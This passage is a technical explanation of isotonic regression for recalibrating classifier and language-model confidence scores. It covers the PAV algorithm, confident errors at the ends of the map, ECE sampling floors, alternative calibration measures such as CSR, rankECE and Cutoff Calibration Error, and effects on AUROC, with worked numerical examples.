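3. Repeat until the values never decrease.

Here is the result for six answers.

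| Score | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the third and fourth answers are in the wrong order. Their fitted values r₃ and r₄ should be as close as possible to their labels, 1 and 0, but r₃ may not exceed r₄, so the best choice is 0.5 for both. The other four fitted values equal their labels.

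A merge can create a new violation on its left. With the labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, merging the third and fourth answers gives a block at 0.5, which is below the second answer's 1. Merging the second answer into the block raises it to 2/3, which is above the fifth answer's 0, so the fifth answer is merged too and the block falls to 0.5. The final values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1. Despite the repeated merges, the running time is proportional to the number of answers once they are sorted.

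Another way to find the solution is to plot the running total of correct answers against the number of answers so far, starting from zero, and stretch a string tightly underneath the points. The string's slope at each answer is the fitted value. For the six answers in the table, the totals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the slope is 0 for the first two answers, 0.5 for the next two and 1 for the last two. According to R Documentation's *Isotonic / Monotone Regression*, the isoreg function in R works this way.

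### Zero calibration error on the fitted data

Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that isotonic regression always has an ECE of zero on the calibration set. This is because each block's value is the share of correct answers in it, so stated probability and observed frequency agree in every block. The choice of bins doesn't affect the result, because all the answers in a block always land in the same bin.

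The ECE on the fitting sample would be zero even if the scores were random numbers. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the scores are unrelated to correctness. The right map is then a constant 0.5, but the fitted map would usually be a staircase that follows random variation in the sample. In the six-answer example, the map assigns a confidence of 1 to the highest scores based on only two labels.

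On new data, the calibration error shrinks as the calibration set grows, but the known guarantee is weak. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that with n calibration labels the error is at most of the order of n^(−1/6) √(log n), and says that whether isotonic regression controls ECE at all in the long run had been an open problem. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes 64 times as many labels. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster.

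*Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) argues that isotonic regression does not harm scores that are already good, because it can fit any non-decreasing map, including the identity. This is an advantage over Platt scaling on raw scores, but a fit to a finite sample may not select the identity. On two of Kull and colleagues' datasets, landsat-satellite and waveform-5000, isotonic regression made log loss slightly worse.

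### One solution for every proper scoring rule

With Platt scaling, minimising the Brier score instead of log loss generally gives a different curve. With isotonic regression it gives the same one. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that the PAV solution is optimal for every regular binary proper scoring rule. These rules have the form

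- loss for a correct answer with confidence p: ∫ ρ(t)/t dt, from p to 1;
- loss for an incorrect answer: ∫ ρ(t)/(1 − t) dt, from 0 to p.

Here ρ assigns weights, which add up to 1, to the decision thresholds t between 0 and 1. "Regular" means that the loss is finite, except possibly when the method was certain and wrong. Equal weights give log loss, and ρ(t) = 6t(1 − t) gives three times the Brier score. Putting all the weight on t = 0.8 gives a loss of 5 for acting on a wrong answer and 1.25 for discarding a right one, which is the four-to-one ratio for which 0.8 is the best threshold.

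Earlier proofs covered only convex losses, which exclude the loss from decisions made at a single threshold. The result also covers these losses, so no non-decreasing map gives a lower loss than isotonic regression on the calibration set, whatever the threshold, though this may not hold for new answers.

### Between the fitted points

PAV assigns values only to the scores in the calibration set, so software needs a rule for the scores in between. Suppose a new answer has a score of 0.70. In the six-answer example, the neighboring scores are 0.60, with a fitted value of 0.5, and 0.80, with a fitted value of 1. scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression* describes linear interpolation, which gives 0.75 here. Apache Spark's *Regression* describes the same rule. R's isoreg produces a step function, so the result is either 0.5 or 1, depending on where the step falls.

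The interpolated 0.75 is not the share of correct answers in any block, so even the guarantee of zero error on the calibration set doesn't cover it. Two libraries can give noticeably different probabilities from the same fit when there are few labels, or in a range where scores are rare. With thousands of labels, the gaps are narrow and how a library fills them hardly matters.

Software also differs in how it handles scores outside the fitted range. Spark returns the value at the nearest end of the range. Scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression* returns a missing value by default, or the end value if the user sets the option "clip".

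### Outputs of exactly 0 and 1

The top of the map depends heavily on the highest-scored answers. Brümmer and du Preez give a formula for the fitted values:

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of min over j ≥ t of (share correct among answers i to j).

For the last answer, j can only be n, so rₙ is the highest share of correct answers in any group that runs up to the top. This share is 1 exactly when the highest-scored answer is correct. The same reasoning shows that the map outputs 1 for the whole unbroken run of correct answers at the top, and 0 for the unbroken run of incorrect answers at the bottom. (This assumes that no scores are tied at the ends.)

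Adding labels does not stop isotonic regression from assigning confidences of exactly 0 or 1. If answers with scores near the top are right 97% of the time, the highest score maps to exactly 1 in 97% of calibration sets, whether they hold a hundred answers or a million. The unbroken run of correct answers at the top averages about 32, so a larger calibration set only narrows the range of scores that map to 1. Even when the scores are random and half of the answers are correct, three out of four calibration sets produce an exact 0, an exact 1 or both.

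Isotonic regression's outputs of exactly 0 or 1 add nothing to the log loss on the calibration set, where every answer given a 1 is correct and every answer given a 0 is wrong. On the test set, one wrong answer given a 1, or one correct answer given a 0, makes the log loss infinite.

Isotonic regression often produces an infinite log loss. Suppose the calibration and test sets are the same size, again with 97% accuracy near the top. The highest-scored wrong answer across both sets is equally likely to be in either. If it is in the test set, it scores above every error in the calibration set, and the map nearly always gives it a confidence of exactly 1. Errors at the top end alone therefore make the log loss infinite in almost half of such experiments. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) points out that the probability of an infinite log loss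 approaches 1 as the test set grows, while Platt scaling with softened labels never has an infinite log loss.

The problem barely affects ECE. If 32 of 1,000 test answers receive a confidence of 1 and one of them is wrong, the 32 answers add only 0.001 to ECE, and the error adds only 0.001 to the Brier score.

### The Calibrated Size Ratio on fifteen datasets

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, designed a measure that is sensitive to confident errors. For N test answers, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR) is

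CSR = (1/N) × Σ 1/(1 − confidence), summed over the wrong answers only.

An error at confidence c counts 1/(1 − c), so an error at 0.5 counts 2, one at 0.9 counts 10 and one at 0.99 counts 100. If the scores are calibrated, a fraction 1 − c of the answers with confidence c are wrong, which cancels this weight and makes the expected CSR 1. A CSR of 10 means a calibrated method would need a test set ten times as large to produce errors like these.

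Chance moves the CSR above or below 1 even for calibrated scores, with a standard deviation of about

σ = (1/N) × √(Σ confidence/(1 − confidence)), summed over all answers.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues call a set of confidences "risky" if its CSR is more than one σ above 1. With 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, for example, σ is 0.3. Ten errors give a CSR of 1, and the set counts as risky once there are 14 errors, which give a CSR of 1.4.

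They trained boosted decision trees with the XGBoost library on ten two-class and five multi-class datasets. They fitted the calibration maps on held-out data and computed the CSR on a separate test set.

| Datasets out of 15 | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR more than one σ above 1 ("risky") | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| CSR more than three σ above 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

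In the simulations, about 10% of perfectly calibrated sets of scores exceeded one σ, so one or two of the fifteen datasets would probably look risky by chance. Platt scaling's three risky datasets are close to that number, but isotonic regression's eleven are far above it. The wine dataset counts as risky with identical figures in all three columns, so recalibration apparently had no effect on it, and it provides no evidence about the methods.

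Martin-Maroto and colleagues blame the blocks at the ends of the isotonic map, and the individual figures support this explanation. They capped all confidences at 1 − 10⁻⁸ to avoid dividing by zero, so an error at a confidence of 1 adds 10⁸/N to the CSR. On the breast cancer data, the CSR after isotonic regression was about 2.6 million, as three such errors among 114 test answers would give. The accuracy of 97.4% also implies three errors, so every wrong answer must have had a confidence of 1.

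However, the size of these numbers depends on the arbitrary limit, and a single error is enough to make a dataset risky. On the diabetes data, the CSR of about 649,000 corresponds to one error at a confidence of 1 among 154 test answers, while the Brier score improved from 0.195 to 0.184. On the adult income data, isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.030 to 0.012 and also improved the Brier score, but the CSR rose from 0.95 to about 33,000. Five errors among some 15,000 test answers would explain this increase. The study is good evidence that isotonic regression often gives a confidence of 1 to wrong answers, but not that its probabilities are worse overall.

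Platt scaling's good result may also be partly due to underconfidence. XGBoost's classifier supplies probabilities, so the study probably used Platt scaling on raw scores, which tends to lower the highest confidences. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Platt scaling gave a CSR of 0.57 and raised ECE from 0.0025 to 0.0095. The CSR classes such a result as safe because it detects only overconfidence.

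### Remedies for the end steps

Clipping is the simplest remedy. Silva Filho and colleagues note that people commonly replace 0 with a small number ε and 1 with 1 − ε. In scikit-learn, the settings y_min and y_max do this during fitting. Clipping makes log loss finite but dependent on ε. Each error at the upper limit has a log loss of −ln ε, which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸.

The choice of ε can decide which of two uncertainty methods looks better. Suppose method A assigns the upper limit, 1 − ε, to two wrong answers out of 500 test answers, and its other answers contribute 0.40 to its log loss. Method B has no such errors and a log loss of 0.44. With ε = 0.01, A's log loss is about 0.42 and A wins, but with ε = 10⁻⁸ it is about 0.47 and B wins. Some software clips automatically when it computes log loss, so the map may have produced exact 0s or 1s even if the result is finite.

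Smoothing the block values makes the correction depend on the amount of evidence. Berta and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which in its usual form replaces k correct answers out of m with (k + 1)/(m + 2). The six-answer example then gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75. A run of 32 correct answers gives 33/34, or about 0.97, which is much more defensible than 1.

Smoothing can put neighbouring blocks in the wrong order, though. If nine of ten answers in one block are correct and the next block contains only one answer, which is correct, smoothing changes their values from 0.9 and 1 to 0.83 and 0.67. Running PAV again on the smoothed values, weighted by block size, fixes this.

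*Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) suggests merging an end block with its neighbour. In the six-answer example, merging the top two blocks gives 0.75 for the last four answers. Whether to merge is a matter of judgement unless further held-out data settle it. Anyone who merges blocks by hand should do so before seeing the test results.

A smooth increasing curve avoids the steps. *CalArena* includes spline methods, which join several simple curves smoothly, and centred isotonic regression, which draws straight lines between the centres of the blocks. Straight lines alone do not solve the problem at the ends, because the top block's centre may still have a value of 1. A curve fitted on the log-odds scale stays strictly between 0 and 1, but it can come too close to either when there are few labels. *CalArena* also tests Venn–Abers predictors, another variant of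 isotonic regression.

### When to use isotonic regression

Isotonic regression is the right choice when labels are plentiful and accuracy rises with the score in a way that no S-shaped or beta curve can fit. Suppose that answers with any score between 0.3 and 0.8 are right half the time and those with higher scores 95% of the time. Isotonic regression can reproduce this jump, which a Platt or beta curve would have to smooth over.

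*Large-scale probabilistic predictors* calculates how much worse a sigmoid can do than the true probabilities. In its example, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the scores are so distorted that the best sigmoid can only give 0.75 to the upper half of the answers and 0.25 to the lower half. Scores squeezed into two tight clusters would have this effect. The sigmoid's log loss is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for the true probabilities. Isotonic regression could approach 0.50 with enough labels, since it uses only the order of the scores.

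How many labels are enough depends on the problem, but scikit-learn puts the figure at roughly 1,000, above which isotonic regression should do as well as Platt scaling or better. Martin-Maroto and colleagues' Brier scores fit this advice:

| Brier score | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (about 114 labels for the map) | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
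| Adult income (thousands) | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| MNIST (thousands) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

With thousands of labels, isotonic regression beat Platt scaling on the Brier score even on the adult income dataset, where it is risky according to the CSR. It is therefore fairly safe to use there for reducing average squared error, but anyone who accepts the highest-confidence answers without review should smooth the end blocks first.

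Isotonic regression is useless when accuracy falls as the score rises, because PAV then merges all the answers into one block and assigns each the base rate. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle tended to write higher confidences for its wrong answers, so it would probably get a nearly constant map. In less extreme cases, the map's flat steps still tie answers that the raw scores ranked, which can change AUROC slightly.

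## Measuring calibration error after recalibration

ECE is hardest to measure when calibration is good, as it usually is after recalibration. Even perfectly calibrated scores have an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the share of correct answers in each bin differs from the true probability by chance. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

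### The sampling floor

Suppose that 1,000 test answers have confidences close to 0.7 and that the confidences are perfectly calibrated. Sort the answers by confidence and cut them into ten bins of 100. The observed accuracy in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046. On average, a normal variable lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap in each bin, and therefore the expected ECE, is

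√(2/π) × √(0.21/100) ≈ 0.037.

With 10,000 answers, each bin holds 1,000 and this floor falls to 0.012. Halving it takes four times as many answers.

The noise matters much less when calibration is bad. If confidence in a bin is too high by 0.10, chance raises the observed gap about as often as it lowers it, so the average observed gap is nearly right. If the true gap is zero, a chance difference in either direction raises the observed gap. The table shows the average ECE for ten bins of 100 answers when accuracy is 70% and confidence is too high by the same amount in every bin.

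| True gap | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ECE | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A recalibration map that reduces the true gap from 0.10 to 0.02 lowers ECE only from 0.10 to 0.04. One test set isn't enough to distinguish a true gap of 0.02 from perfect calibration, because the average ECEs in the two cases differ by 0.003, while ECE varies between test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.009.

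In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner (2022) use an approximate formula and simulated models to show that ECE depends more strongly on test set size when true calibration is better. They also measured how much three recalibration methods improved calibration on test sets of different sizes. With the common estimators, the measured improvement could be substantially too large or too small, and the errors grew as the test sets shrank. An ECE from 500 test answers is therefore not comparable with one from 5,000.

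### The number of occupied bins

The floor also depends on how the scores are spread over the bins. If all 1,000 answers fall into a single bin, the floor is √(2/π) × √(0.21/1,000), or 0.012, the same as for ten bins and 10,000 answers.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give an exact formula for a version of ECE that averages the squared gaps. If calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there are K equal-width bins, the expected value with n answers is

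(1/(6n)) × K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

The 1/6 is the average of p(1 − p) over all probabilities p, and the part after the multiplication sign is the expected number of bins containing at least one answer. Empty bins add no noise.

Calibration error measured after recalibration favours uninformative methods. For example, two perfectly calibrated methods might each be tested on 1,000 answers, with an overall accuracy of 70%. One sorts the answers into five groups of 200, and the other gives all of them nearly the same confidence.

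| | Informative method | Nearly constant method |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences | around 0.42, 0.58, 0.72, 0.84 and 0.94 | around 0.7 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | about 0.5 |
| Average ECE, equal-width bins | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Average ECE, ten equal-mass bins | 0.033 | 0.037 |

With equal-width bins, the method whose confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones has half the ECE of the informative method. Recalibration regularly produces such cases because the best map for a weak score is nearly flat, so almost every answer gets the same confidence. A method can therefore have a lower ECE after recalibration because its score is less informative.

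The Qwen3-8B oracle's written confidence numbers are probably a real example. Their ECE after recalibration was 0.009, but they hardly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. A constant forecast equal to the accuracy on a random half of the samples (about 3,000 answers) would have an expected ECE of about 0.01 on the other half, because the accuracies of the two halves differ by chance. The ECE of 0.009 is therefore no better than a constant forecast would achieve.

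A low ECE is even easier to reach when accuracy is close to 100%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can then give a deceptively low ECE. If 97% of answers are right, a method that always reports a confidence of 1 has an ECE of 0.03 without recalibration.

*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) calculates the floor from the number of test cases in each bin. Simulation can estimate it without a formula. It treats the recalibrated confidences as the true probabilities, draws random labels from them, computes ECE, and averages the result over many repetitions. Either way, the floor has to be calculated separately for each method. A measured ECE near a method's floor gives no evidence of miscalibration, although it doesn't rule out a small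 amount.

### ECE as a map fitted on the test set

Computing binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a recalibration map on the test data and measuring how far it moves the scores. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, prove that this map adds a constant to all the scores in a bin, so each piece of it has a slope of 1. A histogram, which replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy, has flat pieces and is not exactly equivalent. The constant that minimises the Brier score is the bin's accuracy minus its mean confidence, and ECE is the average absolute shift across all scores. In the earlier three-bin example, the shifts are +0.05, −0.15 and −0.20, which give the ECE of 0.155.

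This explains the sampling floor as overfitting. The map has one free constant per bin, and the same labels are used to fit the constants and to judge their size. Adding bins fits more noise, but having too few can hide real errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have confidence 0.82 and are right 87% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.88 and are right 83% of the time. Both groups are off by 0.05, but the bin's gap is zero. Kängsepp and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, as for any other fitted map. They also fitted Platt, beta and isotonic maps to test data, and these were typically closer to the true map than the binned diagram was.

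Choosing the bins well cannot solve the problem completely. If every answer has a different score, the data contain only one label per score. These labels could have come from perfectly calibrated scores around 0.5, or from scores where answers with the same exact score are either always right or always wrong. The squared calibration error is 0 in the first case and about 0.25 in the second. No estimator can distinguish the two cases, so its error is at least about 0.125 in one of them, however large the test set. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this result for scores that can take any value in some interval.

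In practice, accuracy rarely jumps so sharply from one score to the next, so estimates of calibration error can be reasonable. But the result affects the standard maps differently. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* notes that no guarantee on ECE is possible for Platt scaling without further assumptions, because Platt scaling gives different scores different probabilities. Isotonic regression gives many answers the same probability, so their labels can be pooled without assuming anything about how accuracy changes between scores.

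### Alternatives to binned ECE

**Equal-mass bins** each hold the same number of answers. In the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), they consistently had less bias than equal-width bins, which cover equal ranges of confidence and can put most answers in the top bin. They also remove most of the advantage of a nearly constant method, as the last row of the table above shows. However, they handle ties poorly. If isotonic regression gives 400 of 1,000 answers the same value, software must either split the tie arbitrarily or make one large bin, which restores the nearly constant method's advantage.

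A related method increases the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. In the same study, its average absolute bias was about 30% lower than a debiased estimator's, with equal-mass bins for both. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its language-model results. But the number of bins depends on the scores, so two uncertainty methods can again have different floors.

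**Debiased estimators** subtract an estimate of the noise. This is straightforward for squared gaps, because chance adds about a(1 − a)/(m − 1) to the squared gap in a bin with m answers and accuracy a. The corrected total can be negative, and it leaves out errors that cancel within a bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses this omission as the remaining bias of such an estimator.

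For absolute gaps, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds simulated noise to the observed accuracies, measures how much this raises ECE, and subtracts the increase. The correction is too small when calibration is good, because the observed gaps already contain noise. In the example with ten bins of 100 answers, it would lower the floor from 0.037 to about 0.021. It is still better than no correction, because tests based on uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

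**Smooth ECE** replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby scores, so a small change in a score no longer moves an answer from one bin to another. It chooses the width of the neighbourhood automatically. Because it measures the size of a smoothed error, its values aren't directly comparable with those of binned ECE. Smoothing can also average away real errors at closely spaced scores.

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, uses the smallest possible neighbourhoods. It sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its label, multiplies this residual by the next answer's, and averages the products. If the scores are calibrated, neighbouring residuals are independent with mean zero, so the expected value is zero, with no positive floor. In tests on four sentiment classifiers, its average was closer to the squared ECE estimated from 50,000 reviews than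 binned estimates were.

But rankECE is noisy. With 1,000 answers at confidences around 0.7, its standard error is 0.21/√1,000, or 0.0066. If every confidence were too high by 0.05, the squared error would be only 0.0025, less than half that standard error. Comparing mean confidence with overall accuracy would detect the problem, since the gap of 0.05 is more than three times its standard error of 0.0145.

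**The improvement from a second map** is the measure of calibration loss used in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024). It is the drop in a proper score when one adds another calibration map. To check recalibrated confidences, the new map is cross-fitted on the test set, which means that each fold is evaluated with a map fitted on the other folds. This avoids judging a fit on the data that produced it. The drop can also be given as a share of the score before the second map, and this share is 11% for the Brier score in the earlier three-bin example. If the confidences are already well calibrated, the second map has nothing to correct and may make the proper score slightly worse.

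*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) extends this idea to the absolute gaps in ordinary ECE. It uses the second map only to decide whether each held-out confidence is too high or too low. If the confidence is too high according to the map, the answer contributes its confidence minus its label (1 if right, 0 if wrong); otherwise it contributes the label minus the confidence. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 70% of the time, and the map correctly classifies that confidence as too high. A wrong answer contributes 0.8 and a right one −0.2, so the average is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is the true gap. Wrong decisions by the map can only lower the expected total.

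Held-out estimators therefore tend to underestimate calibration error. In a benchmark of 176 two-class classifiers, Berta, Braun and colleagues drew new labels from known calibration maps, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of the trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out versions. The default held-out estimator recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the squared error. Equal-mass ECE was statistically tied with it on the absolute error, and estimators that reuse the test data were better at ranking the eight models for each dataset. An estimator that is too high can still rank methods correctly if it is too high by similar amounts for all of them.

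### A constant forecast can beat the truth

A measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Proper scoring rules are truthful. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that no calibration measure known before theirs had this property.

In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster reports them exactly, and another says 0.5 every time. Without bins, each truthful forecast is unique, so its observed frequency is its own label, 0 or 1. The gap between forecast and observed frequency is therefore at least 1/3, and it averages about 0.48. The constant forecast has a single gap, which averages 0.013 with 1,000 answers and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

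Binning reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. With ten equal-width bins and 1,000 answers, the true probabilities fall into four bins and have an average ECE of about 0.025, twice that of the constant forecast. Even a slightly wrong constant forecast of 0.51 has a lower ECE than the true probabilities, at about 0.015.

Hartline and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for the known measures, replacing all of a method's forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the labels are. Pooling the answers lets positive and negative residuals cancel. Selecting methods or maps by such a measure therefore rewards flatter scores.

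An alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error. For each cut-off between 0 and 1, it splits the answers into two groups, sums the residuals in each group, adds the squares of the two sums and divides by n². It then averages the results over all cut-offs. Its expected value is the error measured against the true probabilities plus Σp(1 − p)/n², where p is each answer's true probability. This noise term is the same for every forecast, so forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected total.

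Reporting the true probabilities gives only a tiny advantage, though. In the example with 1,000 answers, the expected error is 0.00024 for the true probabilities and 0.00025 for the constant forecast, a difference too small to detect with any single test set. The measure removes the incentive to flatten scores, but it can't replace a measure of discrimination.

### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can also decide which calibration map looks better. Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, trained random forests on 1,000 synthetic examples with ten features, where the label depended only on whether the first two features added up to more than 1. On one test set of 200 examples, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.157 to 0.039 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. They also averaged 50 cross-validation runs:

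| Average over 50 runs | No recalibration | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.0655 | 0.0296 | 0.0286 |
| Log loss | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.113 |
| Largest gap in any bin | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Isotonic regression did better by ECE and the Brier score, while Platt scaling did better by log loss. This is probably because isotonic regression can output exactly 0 or 1, and a few confident errors can dominate log loss. Its log loss also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.060 compared with 0.021 for Platt scaling. The 0.009 difference in log loss between the two is small compared with that variation, and the runs all reused the same 1,000 examples, so this is weak evidence that Platt scaling is better even by log loss. The largest gap grew with both maps, probably because recalibration moved most scores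 towards 0 or 1, leaving too few answers in the middle bins to measure their gaps reliably.

Ferrer and Ramos argue for using calibration measures only to diagnose whether a system needs recalibrating, and a proper score to choose between systems. Following that advice avoids rewarding a constant forecast, but it doesn't settle this case, because the two proper scores rank the systems differently. Someone who would suffer badly from a confident error should give more weight to log loss.

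Such disagreements let researchers choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, raise this concern about regression models, which predict quantities rather than answers that are either right or wrong. They found that calibration measures often gave conflicting results for the same recalibration.

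### Measures based on decisions

One can also judge miscalibration by how much it could harm someone who acts on the scores. In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) list four desirable properties of a calibration measure: it should support good decisions, be practical to estimate, change little when the scores change little, and extend beyond yes/no outcomes. They conclude that no existing measure has all four properties and that ECE has only the first.

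*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) shows how the first and third requirements can conflict. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, and a method gives 0.749 when it will happen and 0.751 when it won't. The scores are within 0.001 of a constant forecast of 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated, so the distance to the nearest calibrated forecast is almost zero. But someone who acts whenever the score is at least 0.75 will make the wrong decision every time. ECE does reveal the problem, with a value of about 0.376.

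They propose Cutoff Calibration Error, which can be estimated reliably and still gives a guarantee about decisions. With the answers sorted by confidence, it is the largest absolute sum of residuals over any run of consecutive answers, divided by the total number of answers. A run can't split tied answers. In the earlier three-bin example, if each answer has its bin's mean confidence, the bins' residuals sum to +1, −4.5 and −10. The run with the largest absolute sum covers the upper two bins and gives 14.5/100 = 0.145, slightly below the ECE of 0.155.

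The guarantee concerns decisions made at a threshold t, where acting wrongly incurs a loss of t and wrongly failing to act incurs a loss of 1 − t. On average, using the scores unchanged gives a loss at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error above that of the best non-decreasing map of them. If the error is 0.01, no non-decreasing recalibration can reduce the average loss by more than 0.02 per decision, whatever the threshold.

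Cutoff Calibration Error doesn't use bins, but it also has a sampling floor. For 1,000 calibrated answers with slightly different confidences around 0.7, the floor is about 0.023. For the informative method with five groups, it would be at most 0.021. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on this error for isotonic regression with any finite number of labels. For Platt scaling, they construct a case in which the error remains even with unlimited labels, because the true map isn't a Platt curve.

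## What recalibration does to AUROC and other ranking measures

A strictly increasing map f cannot change AUROC, which depends only on how the scores of correct and incorrect answers are ordered. f(s) > f(t) exactly when s > t, and f(s) = f(t) exactly when s = t, so every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer counts the same after recalibration as before.

Both versions of Platt scaling leave AUROC unchanged when the slope is positive, as does temperature scaling of a single score. Beta calibration also leaves it unchanged when neither a nor b is negative and at least one is positive. Published AUROCs sometimes change after recalibration, occasionally by several hundredths, because the map had flat steps or sloped downwards, or because more than one map was used.

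### Other measures that use only the order

The proof works for any measure that depends only on how the answers are ranked, such as accuracy among the hundred most confident answers or the ROC curve. For each threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of correct answers at or above the threshold against the share of incorrect answers at or above it, and AUROC is the area under this curve. The number of answers above a fixed confidence of 0.8 depends on the confidence values themselves, so the proof doesn't cover it.

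Risk–coverage curves also use only the order. They describe selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is its error rate on those. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, give the usual formula for the area under the curve when no scores are tied:

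area = (1/N) × Σ (error rate among the i most confident answers), for i from 1 to N.

The six answers from the isotonic regression example had the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, from the lowest score to the highest. If we add the answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, the error rates among the answers included so far are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 1/2. Their average is 0.247, and a lower average is better.

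Luo and colleagues also report a case where temperature scaling did not help reach a target accuracy. They trained a language model with a reward only for correct answers, which left it stating near-total confidence whether it was right or wrong. They then looked for a confidence threshold at which it would be 75% accurate on medical exam questions. At the highest possible threshold, 1, its accuracy was 66.6%. Temperature scaling compressed the confidences into the range from 0.38 to 0.62, which lowered the highest possible threshold to 0.62. That was much closer to the actual accuracy, but it selected the same answers, so accuracy was still 66.6%.

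Reaching the target required a different ranking of confidences. Luo and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on the order of its confidences, and it was 78.9% accurate on the test questions it answered. That figure is imprecise because the model answered only about 38 questions, or 3% of the test set.

### Ties from isotonic regression

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can tie them. In the six-answer example, the fitted map sends the scores 0.50 and 0.60 both to 0.5. This tie affects one of the nine pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

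| AUROC | On the fitting labels (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) | On new labels at the same scores (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8/9 = 0.889 | 9/9 = 1 |
| After isotonic regression | 8.5/9 = 0.944 | 8.5/9 = 0.944 |

Tying that pair adds half a pair to the AUROC count on the fitting labels, where the raw scores had it in the wrong order, and subtracts half a pair on the new labels, where they had it in the right order.

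The general rule follows from the same count. Pairs on different steps of the map keep their order, and pairs on the same step now count one half. For each step b, let w_b be the share of all correct–incorrect pairs that have both answers on that step, and let A_b be the raw AUROC among the answers on it. Then

change in AUROC = Σ_b w_b × (1/2 − A_b).

AUROC rises if the raw scores ranked the answers within a step worse than chance, and falls if they ranked them better than chance. It changes by at most half the share of pairs that lie on the same step.

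Isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the calibration set. Pool adjacent violators merges answers only where accuracy fails to rise with the score. However a finished step is split by score, the lower-scored part is at least as accurate as the higher-scored part. The raw scores therefore rank the answers on that step no better than chance, and A_b is at most 1/2.

Berta and colleagues prove the stronger result that, on the fitting data, isotonic regression turns the ROC curve into its convex hull. The hull is like a string stretched over the top of the curve, so it bridges every dent. In the six-answer example, the original curve runs from (0, 2/3) across to (1/3, 2/3) and then up to (1/3, 1). The hull replaces this corner with a straight line, adding a triangle of area 1/18, or 0.056, which accounts for the rise in AUROC from 0.889 to 0.944. Their proof starts from the plot of running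 totals, where isotonic regression corresponds to a string stretched underneath the points. Changing the axes of that plot turns the points into the ROC curve and the string into its hull.

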